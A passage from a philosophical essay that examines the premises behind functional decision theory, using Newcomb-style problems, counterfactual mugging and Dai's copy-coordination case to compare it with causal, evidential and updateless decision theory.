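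Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a follower of CDT always skips. But suppose there are exactly 36 chances to go, so that she needs every one. She can use backward induction, which means working out her last choice first and reasoning back from it:

1. On the last day, with 35 sessions done, going costs $1,000 and causes a gain of $1,000,000, so she goes.
2. On the day before, she can foresee this. Going leads to $1,000,000 at the cost of two sessions, a net gain of $998,000, so she goes.
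3. By the same reasoning, going on the first day leads to a net gain of $964,000, so she goes then too.

A follower of CDT therefore attends every session if she expects to keep the same values and continue choosing well. She treats today's session as a cause of tomorrow's because it leaves her one session closer to the prize. If she had a few spare days, she would still get fit, because she would go once she had none left. If fitness came gradually, she would not need to look ahead, since each session would be worth about $27,800 to her.

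She also doesn't need much confidence in her later selves. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that she will finish if she starts, and that otherwise she will give up just before the last session, when she would lose the most by it. Starting is still worth $64,900 more than staying at home. Skipping the first session makes sense only if she is nearly certain that she would give up. That certainty would probably come from a history of giving up, which a follower of FDT can't ignore either, because it is evidence that her procedure can output "go" today and "skip" next month.

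The example works better if there is no deadline and she cares slightly more about today's comfort than tomorrow's. Each day she would rather start tomorrow, and there is no last day from which to reason back. If she puts off the first session, she will face almost exactly the same choice the next day, with no sessions done and as much time ahead of her as before. These choices plausibly share an output, and if that output is "start tomorrow", she never starts. After each session, the same argument applies to putting off the next. She therefore needs dependence between one postponement and the next, not between the first session and the thirtieth.

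Yudkowsky and Soares give another example where backward induction is no help. Ten people must each decide, without knowing what the others choose, whether to spend $1,000 to get into a voting booth. Each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. A follower of CDT votes only if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will all vote. If the others choose independently and are equally likely to vote, each must be more than about 46% likely to vote for the chance to be that high. If all ten expect the others to stay at home, nobody votes. Ten followers of FDT who know that they reason alike can treat their votes as a single output, so they all vote. The gym-goer can usually influence her later selves in the ordinary way, because they start from whatever she does today. The traveller is more like one of the voters, because the driver made his decision without seeing hers.

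## Whether control of the output justifies setting observations aside

In the city, the traveller knows that the driver has already judged in her favour, even if his judgement depended on the output she is now choosing. Under the fifth premise, she should compare her options using a prior on which her rescue is still uncertain. Much of the argument rests on this premise, because the others concern what depends on her output. They leave open whether she may treat her rescue as unsettled when she can see that it is settled.

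### What a prior changes

A follower of FDT uses what she observes, even though she ranks her options by a prior. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, her observations determine which output she is choosing.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) describes, for another purpose, a bet that helps explain why this usually gives ordinary advice. A ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before you decide whether to buy it, an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. Someone who ignored the oracle would value the ticket at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 and foolishly buy it. A follower of FDT sets only her output for the case in which the oracle announces tails. If the oracle is never wrong, that output matters only when the coin lands tails, so buying is worth 0.5 × −$50 = −$25 by the prior, and she refuses. She would also refuse if she conditioned on the announcement,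 since buying would then be worth −$50.

In general, suppose x is what she observes and a is her output for x. Her expected utility by the prior is:

EU(a) = P(x) · E(V | x, a) + P(not x) · E(V | not x)

With the oracle, her choice of a changes only the term E(V | x, a), her expected value after observing x. Multiplying this term by P(x) cannot reverse the order of her options, so she may as well condition on x. The two methods can disagree only if her output for x also affects how likely she is to observe x, or what happens to her when she observes something else. In the hitchhiker's problem, what the traveller would do in the city affects her chance of reaching it.

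### Three ways to evaluate a full box

The transparent Newcomb problem has the same feature. Suppose the agent sees that box B is full, and that she would take both boxes if it were empty. Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate her options by the prior, as follows. If her output for a full box is "take one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor is right and she gets $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that it is wrong, leaves the box empty and lets her collect only $1,000. The total is $990,010. If her output is "take both", there is a 1% chance that the predictor wrongly fills the box and she gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she gets $1,000. These come to $10,010 and $990, or $11,000 in all, so she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

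These sums do not match the formula printed just before them. That formula includes the condition "Obs = full" after the step that sets her output, although the general formula for FDT has no such term. If she follows it literally, she sets her output and then discards every case in which she does not see a full box. If she sets the output to "take one box", only the cases where the predictor is right remain, and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "take both", only the cases where the predictor is wrong remain, and she gets $1,001,000, so she should take both. The extra condition is probably a slip, but it reverses the advice.

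She could also condition before she sets her output, a method that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider. She first infers what she can from the full box about background facts, which do not depend on her output. In their model, the relevant background fact is whether the predictor is right on this occasion. She then sets her output and recalculates everything that depends on it, including what she sees. Pearl evaluates counterfactuals in this order, which is also familiar from everyday reasoning. If you say that your lawn would be dry if it hadn't rained, you rely on your knowledge that the sprinkler was off, but you don't assume that the lawn would still be wet just because you see that it is wet now.

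With this method, the values depend on how likely she thought she was to take one box before she looked.

| Earlier credence that she would take one box on seeing it full | Chance that the predictor is right, given a full box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | $999,898 | $1,102 |
| 50% | 99% | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 10% | 91.7% | $916,750 | $84,333 |
| 1% | 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 |

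She should take one box unless her earlier credence was below about 1%. The hitchhiker's problem has the same threshold. A traveller who could honestly promise to pay was almost certain that she would, so when she reaches the city she values paying at about −$1,000 and refusing at about −$1,000,000.

MacDermott and colleagues claim that acting as you would ideally have precommitted to act requires you to stop conditioning on your observations. This claim is too strong for these two problems. If the traveller conditions first, she uses everything she has learned about the background facts and still pays. She gives up only the assumption that she would have reached the city whatever her output was.

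### Letting an observation vary

Conditioning last has a serious fault, which Gallow identifies in a different setting. You and your sister each have a Christmas present. One contains a toy and the other coal, but you don't know which. The toy is worth 100 to you and the coal nothing. You are about to put a decorative sticker on one of the presents, and the oracle tells you that you will put it on the one with the toy. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock thinks you should suppose each act first and condition on the oracle's news afterwards. Putting the sticker on your own present is then worth 100, and putting it on your sister's is worth nothing. Gallow objects that the sticker does not affect what is in the presents. If you condition on the news first and then suppose each act, both acts are worth 50, so it doesn't matter where you put the sticker.

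An agent who conditions last in the transparent Newcomb problem makes the same mistake. She insists that the box is full whichever output she supposes, so when she supposes "take both" she has to conclude that the predictor is wrong, even though her output does not affect whether the predictor is wrong.

The mistake is worse in the case of the blackmailer who writes about termites. He sends his letter only if either the house is sound and the woman will pay, or it has termites and she won't. If she sets her output to "pay" and then conditions on the letter, the house is sound and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse" and then conditions on the letter, the house has termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, as a follower of EDT would. If she conditions first, the letter may change her estimate of the chance of termites, but that estimate is the same for both outputs. Paying can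 then only add to her losses, so she refuses.

This case also helps clarify updateful FDT. MacDermott and colleagues write its formula with the observation as a condition, say that its followers take both transparent boxes, and add that it intuitively disagrees with EDT about the termites. Conditioning on the observation after setting the output gives the answer they want for the boxes but not for the termites. To get both answers, a follower of updateful FDT has to condition first, then set her output, and then hold fixed what she has already seen. Without the last step, she would let the contents of the visible box vary.

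That refusal is hard to reconcile with the fourth premise. She already treats the contents of an opaque box as varying with her output. The predictor works in much the same way when the box is transparent, so she needs some reason to treat the contents as fixed in that case.

Seeing the money makes her certain that box B is full, but that certainty is not enough reason to hold its contents fixed when she considers taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor is perfect and box B is opaque. A follower of FDT who knows that she will take only box B is certain that it is full, yet she supposes that it is empty when she considers taking both. She might reply that this certainty comes from knowing what she will choose, and that she loses it when she sets that knowledge aside to deliberate. When she can see the money, her certainty has a separate source. This is a real difference in her evidence, but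 you can also see for yourself that your lawn is wet and still judge that it would have been dry without the rain.

A defender of CDT will object that nobody has to consider yesterday's rain when making a decision. When a choice gives you evidence about something outside your control, Gallow recommends the test of imagining how the choice looks to a better-informed onlooker. Someone watching the traveller at the cash machine would see her give away $1,000 for nothing. But the test also favours taking both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, since a friend who could see inside box B would always want the agent to take the extra $1,000. Anyone who accepts the fourth premise has already rejected this test. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that premise, rather than to accept it for hidden boxes and drop it for visible ones.

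### When she expects to refuse

Conditioning first has its own difficulty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, a single variable settles whether the predictor is right. Once the agent sees a full box, the predictor is right if and only if she is going to take one box. The table's threshold of about 1% before she looks therefore corresponds to about 50.03% afterward. If her confidence that she will leave the $1,000 is then below this threshold, she should take it according to the method. An agent who feels strongly tempted could treat her temptation as evidence that the predictor is wrong about her, and then take the $1,000 in accordance with the theory.

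Gallow describes a similar problem for CDT. Your fairy godmother has left a cake in either Aleppo or Damascus, depending on where she predicted you would go. A causal calculation favours whichever city you expect to go to. Gallow thinks that what is rational should not depend in this way on what you expect to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about EDT, saying that its followers' choices are "at the mercy of" their priors. Evaluating the options by the unconditioned prior avoids the problem, because the values are $990,010 and $11,000 however likely the agent thinks she is to take one box.

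Much of the trouble comes from the single variable. It implies that a driver who mistakenly believes a false promise would also have disbelieved a true one from the same traveller. That is a strange assumption about a judge of character. It is more natural to suppose that he has a 1% chance of disbelieving a true promise and a separate 1% chance of believing a false one. If the predictor's possible errors are independent in this way, an agent who sees a full box should take one box as long as she is now more than about 1.1% sure that she will. (Before she looked, she would have needed a credence of only about 0.011%.)

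The method still advises someone who is practically certain that she will take both boxes to take them. She has good reason to think that the predictor has already made a mistake in her favour, so she stands to keep the million as well as the $1,000. The traveller in the desert who paid attention to her own honesty is not in that position. But the example shows that someone who conditions first needs to know how the predictor would have responded to each output on this occasion, as well as how often it is right. Someone who evaluates by the prior needs to know only how often it is right.

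### A coin that does not depend on the output

So far, the agent has been able to set an observation aside because it depended on her output. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, the observation does not depend on her output. A stranger who predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. He explains all this, tells you truthfully that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100. You will never meet him again.

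Calculated from the prior, an output of "pay" is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and an output of "refuse" is worth $0. Paying has the higher value even if the stranger predicts poorly, as long as his chance of rewarding someone who would pay is more than one percentage point above his chance of rewarding someone who would not.

If you condition first, you learn that the coin landed tails. Since the coin does not depend on your output, it stays tails whichever output you suppose.

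| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Using the prior | $4,950 | $0 |
| Conditioning first | −$100 | $0 |

The stranger's prediction depends on your output just as much as the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's. But if the traveller's output were "refuse", she would probably not be in the city, whereas if yours were "refuse", you would still be facing a stranger whose coin had landed tails. That output would change only what he would have given you if the coin had landed heads.

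Gallow gives a reason to hold the coin fixed, using an example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had taken the bet, even though the coin had an even chance of landing either way when you declined. Gallow infers that when we suppose a different choice, we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of it, including the results of chance events. A follower of FDT can adopt the same rule with "subjunctively" in place of "causally". She may then let the driver's judgement vary, but she must hold the stranger's coin fixed.

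Subjunctive dependence therefore supports paying the driver but not paying the stranger. Yet before the toss, anyone who wanted money would have committed herself to pay the stranger, since the commitment was worth $4,950. So facts about dependence alone do not show that she should act as she would have committed herself to act. That conclusion requires the whole fifth premise, including the instruction to weigh a coin outcome that she knows did not occur.

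The agent might have aims that make this reasonable. Suppose the stranger tossed no coin but approached two sisters, asked one for $100, and gave the other $10,000 if he predicted that the first would pay. If the first sister cares about the second's money as much as her own, she has an excellent reason to output "pay". For the same reasoning to apply to the coin toss, the agent would have to care about how well off she would have been after heads as though somebody were there to receive the money. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post makes this point about a momentary agent who accepts FDT's account of dependence. Before the toss, she cares about what happens after either result, but once she has seen tails, she no longer cares about what happens after heads.

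Yudkowsky and Soares offer another defence, based on the value of information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. A follower of EDT violates this principle, because she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. Followers of FDT never pay to avoid information, because they act as they would have precommitted to act. Someone who first conditions on what she observes would not pay for the blindfold either, unless she is nearly certain that she would take both boxes. But she would pay up to $4,950 to give the stranger a binding answer before learning how the coin landed.

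That is a real disadvantage, but she bears it before the toss. The principle compares what she expects before she gets the information with what she does afterwards. A defender of momentary agents can accept that the woman before the toss would prefer her later self not to find out the result, much as one person might prefer another to stay uninformed. The defender can still deny that this preference gives the woman who has seen tails any reason to pay.

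### Whose prior she uses

The value of $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of 50%, and after the toss nobody involved believes that. The natural suggestion is that the prior belongs to the agent's earlier self. Meacham works out a theory of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which picks an act for every decision problem the agent could face:

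CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here CS is the proposition that she acts according to a particular strategy, w ranges over possible worlds, and ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it prescribes for her present situation. Meacham points out that she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan to do this. He also denies that she ignores what she has learned, since her current credences can affect which act the strategy prescribes, though not how she ranks the strategies.

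A defender of momentary agents can't accept cohesive decision theory because it relies on past attitudes, and its use of initial utilities is especially hard to accept. If Hedden's Russian nobleman started out as a leftist, the theory would require him at sixty to use his money for causes he now opposes.

Meacham gives a second version that uses only present attitudes. The agent keeps her current utilities and averages over the initial credences that she now thinks she may have had:

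CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

The term cr(icᵢ) is how confident she is now that her initial credences were icᵢ. Suppose she is 80% sure that she started out thinking the stranger's coin was fair, and 20% sure that she gave heads only a 10% chance. On the first possibility, a strategy of paying is worth $4,950. On the second, it is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910. The weighted average is $4,142, so she pays.

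This satisfies Hedden's Synchronicity but conflicts with Impartiality, because she also has beliefs about other people's initial credences, and the formula gives weight only to her own. The formula also makes her reason to pay depend on her history in an odd way. Suppose a machine created someone a minute ago who already knew that the coin had landed tails. This person never had any credences on which heads was still possible, so the formula implies that she should refuse. It also implies that an exact duplicate who falsely seemed to remember waiting for the toss should pay.

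Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences a person happened to have, and prefers to understand ic as something like her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. She need not have held these credences in the past. Gallow describes an ur-prior as the credences a person is disposed to hold without evidence, and she can have that disposition now. Hedden goes further and holds that there is a uniquely rational prior, the same for everyone, so an agent who uses it gives no special authority to her former self.

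*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* explains that Hedden replaces conditionalization with a rule that uses this prior: your credence in any claim H should be p(H | E), where p is the uniquely rational prior and E is all the evidence you have now. If you have forgotten nothing, this rule agrees with conditionalization. In another paper, Meacham proposes a different substitute, in which you condition each of the credences you think you had before on your new evidence and average the results.

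A momentary agent can therefore have a prior without answering to her past. But in both substitutes she conditions it on her evidence before she relies on it. If she returned to the unconditioned prior when acting, she would use one set of probabilities to decide what to believe about the coin and another to decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the mathematics allows this. They rely on Joyce's view that theories of choice disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts, and his theorem leaves that perspective open. So an agent who uses the prior can still count as maximising expected utility, but the theorem gives her no reason to choose that prior over her current credences.

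An evidence-free prior also leaves out too much. The calculation for the stranger assumes that he rewards people who would pay, which you learn only when he explains his rules. If you set aside all your evidence, you have to consider strangers with other rules. Imagine another stranger who tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. If the prior makes you equally likely to meet either of them, and never both, outputting "pay" is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 and outputting "refuse" is worth 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500. You should then refuse because of the second stranger, even though you know you have not met him.

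Followers of FDT avoid such results in practice by using a prior that already includes the rules of the problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's probabilities include the predictor's 99% accuracy and omit only what is in the box. Followers of FDT therefore need a principle for deciding which evidence to include in the prior. "Include whatever you knew before the coin was tossed" would give the usual answer to the stranger, but it is unclear why an earlier time should matter to a momentary agent. "Include whatever does not depend on your output" does not refer to the past and fits the rest of FDT well. However, the result of the toss does not depend on her output, so she would have to include it and would refuse.

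### DiGiovanni's objection

DiGiovanni objected that a policy of taking one transparent box makes the most money in expectation only under a prior that leaves the contents uncertain. The agent in front of the boxes can see what they contain, so to call the policy best she has to evaluate it from a perspective she no longer has.

Meacham had already answered a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory, that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences rather than her initial ones. He argues that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences, because she currently believes that this is what the theory tells her to do.

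This shows that DiGiovanni cannot just assume that an agent should rank her options by what she now believes. But it doesn't favor either side, since each assumes the standard that the other rejects. DiGiovanni's view also has more than a definition to support it. Ordinarily, you gather evidence because you want to act on it, so anyone who holds that you should act on probabilities you know to be out of date needs to explain why.

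A better reply is available when the observation depends on the output. The agent in front of the full box can use her current credences, including her certainty that the box is full, rather than a prior she has given up, to judge how the predictor is likely to have responded to each output. She then supposes that her output is "take both" and finds that the box would probably have been empty. She is not pretending to be ignorant of what is in the box, any more than you pretend not to see your wet lawn. DiGiovanni can still deny that this supposition should guide her choice. He says that once she is certain of the contents, her decision cannot make it more likely that the million is there. But that is a dispute about the fourth premise, not about whose beliefs she should use.

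The reply does not help with the stranger's coin. There, nothing the agent currently believes makes paying look better than refusing, whatever she supposes about her output. To recommend paying, a defender of FDT has to use a probability for heads that the agent no longer accepts, so DiGiovanni's objection fully applies. He allows that it might have been reasonable for an earlier self to talk herself into being updateless, since she stood to gain from it. But he notes that people also appeal to updatelessness where there was never an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the present one. The person whom the machine created after the toss has no such earlier self, so if she ought to pay, it cannot be because she once had something to gain.

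Meacham thinks we are justified in accepting a version of cohesive decision theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. That standard offers some support for paying the driver, since many people feel that the traveller should pay, but much less for handing $100 to a stranger who can do nothing in return. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions about such cases and appeal instead to how much utility an agent can expect.

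## Choosing one output or a whole policy

Under the second premise, a momentary agent chooses among the possible outputs of her decision algorithm for the input she has now. Under the sixth, she chooses a policy, which also assigns outputs to inputs she does not have. The step from one to the other needs an argument. When the traveller thinks at the cash machine, she settles what her procedure outputs once she has reached the city, but it is not obvious that she also settles what it would output if she had observed something else.

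Subjunctive dependence does not close this gap by itself, because a function's output for one input need not determine its output for another. If you suppose that 6288 + 1048 had come to 3159, you know what to suppose about every calculator working out that sum, but not what to suppose about 678 × 987.

FDT's formula sets a single output. In similar notation, the version for policies, which Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, is:

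π* = argmax_π E(V | do(FDT(P, G, –) = π)), and then act = π*(x)

Here π is a policy, and the dash means that the agent sets the function's outputs for all observations at once. She finds the best policy, π*, and looks up what it assigns to her own observation, x. This takes far more work than choosing one output. With two acts and twenty possible observations, she has 1,048,576 policies to compare instead of two outputs.

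### When the two methods agree

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent needs one output for a full box and another for an empty one, so she has four policies. By the prior, they are worth the following amounts:

| | Takes both boxes if B is empty | Takes only B if it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only B if it is full | $990,010 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes if B is full | $11,000 | $10,010 |

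The top row is better in either column, and the left column is better in either row, so she can choose each output separately and still arrive at the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent facing a full box can be unsure what she would do with an empty one, since this does not affect which output is better.

The methods can come apart when the best output for one observation depends on the output for another.

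### Two copies with different numbers

As the LessWrong page *updateless decision theory* recounts, Dai noticed that agents who follow UDT 1.0, his original version of the theory, sometimes fail to coordinate. He gave a simple example in 2010.

Someone trustworthy tells you that you have just been copied and that each copy has a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if you choose different letters and nothing if you choose the same one.

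In Dai's problem, the copies can win because a single function can output A for one number and B for the other. Without the numbers, the two deterministic copies would have exactly the same input and would choose the same letter, whatever their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game, in which someone keeps a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The follower always loses, and they regard the game as unfair to her.

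Suppose copy 1 tries to choose her output without choosing a policy. She has to decide what copy 2 would do if she output A. If she supposes copy 2 would also output A, then by the same reasoning copy 2 would output B if she did. Both letters then appear worth nothing, so she has no reason to prefer either.

If she supposes instead that copy 2 would do the opposite, both letters appear worth $10. She is indifferent again, so she might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

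Dai considers only these two possibilities, but FDT's graph suggests a third, in which copy 1 holds copy 2's output fixed because no arrow connects it to her own. Let q be her probability that copy 2 chooses B. Choosing A is worth $10 × q, and choosing B $10 × (1 − q). If q is 50%, both are worth $5, and she is still indifferent. If she realises that they would both break the tie by choosing A, she should switch to B, but copy 2 can realise this and switch too.

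Now suppose she compares policies:

| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

In Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent finds the best policy without considering her number, then applies that policy to her number. If both copies select "A for 1, B for 2", copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

Two policies tie for best here, but choosing a whole policy can also help when there is no tie. Suppose "B for 1, A for 2" pays each copy $12 and the rest of the table stays the same, so it is now the only best policy. If each copy expects the other to follow "A for 1, B for 2" and holds the other's output fixed, both will settle for $10, because either would get nothing if she changed alone.

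The agent in UDT 1.0 already evaluates outputs without conditioning on what she observes, so the fifth premise does not solve Dai's problem. The argument also needs the sixth premise.

### One person on two days

Dai's problem can arise without copying anyone. Suppose a woman chooses A or B on Monday and again on Tuesday. A drug erases her memory of Monday, along with any plan she made beforehand. Each morning she reads a sheet that gives the rules and the day. On Wednesday she gets $10 if she chose different letters on the two days.

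If she could remember Monday, she would choose the other letter on Tuesday. Because she can't, she is in the same position as the two copies. She needs her decisions on the two days to differ, while the person deciding whether to go to the gym needs similar decisions on different days to match.

This problem has one agent on the usual way of counting, so it seems to be a counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's tentative suggestion that policies matter only when there are several agents. A defender of momentary agents can count the woman on Monday and the woman on Tuesday as two agents, and then the suggestion still holds. But in that case policies matter within a single life, wherever a person's choices have to fit together and she cannot keep track of them.

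A policy can also be useful when no one chooses twice. A predictor could show you one of two numbers, chosen at random, and pay you $10 if it forecasts that you would have picked a different letter on seeing the other number. Only the predictor ever works out your output for the number you did not see. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the predictor is a second agent. But a policy is useful because the value of one output depends on another, however many people are choosing.

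### Whether a policy is an option

The formula for policies assigns each policy an expected utility. Hedden points out that we can assign an expected utility to any proposition, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition would score very highly, but it makes no sense to say that you ought to bring it about, because it is not one of your options. So an agent's ability to rank policies does not show that she can choose one.

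Hedden sets three conditions for something to be an option. You must be able to do it, you must believe that you are able to do it, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same option. He illustrates them with Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could wade across, but she seriously doubts that she can, and it would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden concludes that we should assess her decision to cross, or to try to cross, and not the crossing itself.

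Hedden does not commit to an account of which decisions a person can make, but he discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something as long as you do not believe you would fail to do it if you decided to. This view fits Hedden's conditions, because it makes the decisions open to you depend only on what you believe.

One policy is to choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the woman can decide to choose B, but she cannot decide to have chosen A the day before. On Monday, she can decide to choose A, and by Bratman's test she may also be able to decide to choose B the next day, if she trusts that she will. But the drug will erase that decision, so it does nothing to bring about the second choice. She can also decide now to adopt the rule "A if it is Monday, B if it is Tuesday", but on Monday the second half of the rule has no effect on what she does.

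On Hedden's view, then, a policy that covers both days is not an option on either day. The sixth premise is false if it means that a momentary agent chooses an output for every input. A defender can weaken the premise to say that the agent should choose the output that the best policy assigns to her present input. Her options are still the outputs for that input, as in the second premise, and she uses policies only to rank them.

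With the premise in this form, the woman can reason as follows on either day:

1. She ignores which day it is and lists the four policies.
2. She works out what each policy would earn.
3. She selects the best one.
4. She checks the day and chooses the letter that the policy assigns to it.

The first three steps use the same information on both days, so they are the same computation, like the two calculators working out one sum, and must have the same result. Only the last step differs. When the woman settles on Monday which policy comes out best, she also settles what those three steps will produce on Tuesday, in whatever sense the second premise allows her to settle an output at all. Each day she works out the answer again and applies it to that day, without obeying her other self or relying on an earlier plan.

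This is a good defence for anyone who already accepts FDT's account of dependence, but it works only if she reasons in this order. If she starts from the fact that it is Monday, her reasoning has different inputs on the two days from the beginning, and the results may not fit together.

A critic can ask why the woman should ignore which day it is when she already knows. Dai thinks of the task as designing an algorithm that will do well on any input, and a designer has an obvious reason to prefer one that compares policies, but the woman on Monday is not designing anything. She might reply that she expects to select the best policy on Tuesday too. In the version with a $12 prize, this means she expects to choose A on Tuesday, so choosing B on Monday is worth $12 and choosing A is worth nothing. Even a follower of CDT would choose B given that expectation, but would choose A if she expected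 to follow the $10 policy on Tuesday. Her expectations can support either policy, so her reason for using the better one has to come from the computation that the two days share.

### When two policies are equally good

In Dai's original problem, two policies are each worth $10, so the shared computation does not have a unique result. His agent picks "A for 1, B for 2", and this succeeds only because the other copy breaks the tie in the same way.

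If the copies break the tie differently, they are certain to fail. Suppose copy 1 selects "A for 1, B for 2" while copy 2 selects "B for 1, A for 2". Both then choose A, even though each applies her policy correctly. If they swap policies, both choose B. If each copy picks one of the two policies at random, their policies match half the time, for an average of $5. They would do just as well by tossing a coin between the letters.

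This gets worse in larger problems. If a woman without memory had to choose a different letter out of ten on each of ten days, 3,628,800 policies would tie for best. If she picked one of these policies at random each morning, her chance of success would be about 0.036%.

In a sense, the tie-breaking rule must be part of the algorithm, because the algorithm gives exactly one output for each input. The instruction to maximise expected utility does not specify how to break ties, so strictly speaking it describes a family of functions. Exact copies run the same function from that family and so share its tie-breaking rule. The woman shares the rule with herself on the other day as long as the drug does not change her habits.

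But her beliefs and aims do not require her to use that rule. Suppose the copies are labeled with card suits instead of numbers, one with clubs and the other with spades, and each assigns A to whichever suit comes first. Clubs come first alphabetically, but spades outrank clubs in bridge. If the copy with clugs uses alphabetical order and the copy with spades uses bridge order, both choose A. Neither has misjudged the value of any policy. Two followers of FDT with the same aims and knowledge can therefore fail to coordinate because their algorithms differ in a detail that the theory doesn't specify.

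Evidence that she follows the rule can give the woman an ordinary reason to follow it. If she knows that she nearly always goes by the alphabet, she can expect to choose B on Tuesday, which makes A the better choice on Monday. This reasoning is consistent with Hedden's Impartiality, since she would use evidence about a stranger's habits in the same way. A has the higher expected value on Monday as long as she is more than 50% sure that she will choose B on Tuesday.

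A norm across time might require her to break the tie on Tuesday as she did on Monday, but in her case it gives her no help that she can use. If she has evidence of what she did on Monday, she does not need the norm, because wanting the $10 is enough reason to choose the other letter. If she has no evidence, she cannot tell what the norm requires.

It is more useful to someone who can remember. Hedden describes a person who has no preference between a scuba trip and a safari, even if one comes with an extra $50. The tickets are in two boxes. She first decides which box to put $50 in, and later takes one of the boxes. Suppose she puts the money in with the scuba ticket and then takes the safari ticket. Her preferences permit each choice, yet she ends up with a safari and no money when she could have had a safari and $50. Hedden thinks this doesn't show that she was irrational, just as the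 nobleman's two gifts don't show that he was.

FDT's formula requires exact values, which she does not have, but she could still compare policies. Two of the best are "Put the money with the scuba ticket and take that box" and "Put the money with the safari ticket, and take the safari ticket wherever the money is". If she follows the first policy when she places the money and the second when she takes a box, she again gets the safari without the $50. She avoids this if her algorithm selects the same policy both times, but a momentary agent is not obliged to make it do so. A norm of sticking to her first choice would rule out the loss directly.

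Ties are also a problem for the conclusion of the six-premise argument, that an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act. Before the drug, the woman would have been happy to commit herself to either of the two best policies. On Monday one of them requires A and the other requires B, so the conclusion doesn't settle what she should do unless there is a fact about which policy she would have picked. If she had bound herself, say by arranging for someone to hand her the right letter each morning, she would have been sure of the $10. If she merely acts as if she were bound, she gets it only if she happens to break the tie the same way on both days.

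## Whether a policy's success gives the acting agent a reason

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers end up with more utility. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, followers of CDT and EDT almost always find box B empty, and followers of FDT almost always find it full.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what parents would want. They argue that whichever theory you defend, you would be glad to hear that a daughter you love followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants out of life. They find it absurd that, if CDT were the correct theory of rationality, you might have to hide the textbooks from her in case she was persuaded.

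Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the complaint that the predictor rewards irrational people. They agree that somebody could reward any decision rule, including choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but they point out that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to any agent who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons.

### Fair problems

To exclude cases like the alphabet rule, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A problem is unfair in this sense if a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, or pays people for what they would do in some other problem. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but admit they have no formal definition of fairness.

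Schwarz doubts that a neutral definition of fairness exists. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot affect. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. FDT does best only on a reading of "depends" that Schwarz considers tailored to FDT.

A commenter on his post describes a case that shows the difficulty. As Schwarz reconstructs it, Alice reads about FDT before paying Fred for walking her dog. She works out that FDT would require him to return $9 if she later asked for it. This amuses her so much she pays him $20 instead of $10. On Friday she explains all this and asks for the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 for returning the money with $10 for keeping it, and returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20.

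Although Alice treats Fred the same way whichever theory he follows, the case meets the definition of fairness for a follower of FDT but not for a follower of CDT. If Fred follows CDT, he gets his extra $10 because of what followers of a different theory would do, not because of his own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a similar problem with the game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT follower. They know of no general way to turn it into an equivalent game for followers of another theory.

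### Mechanical blackmail

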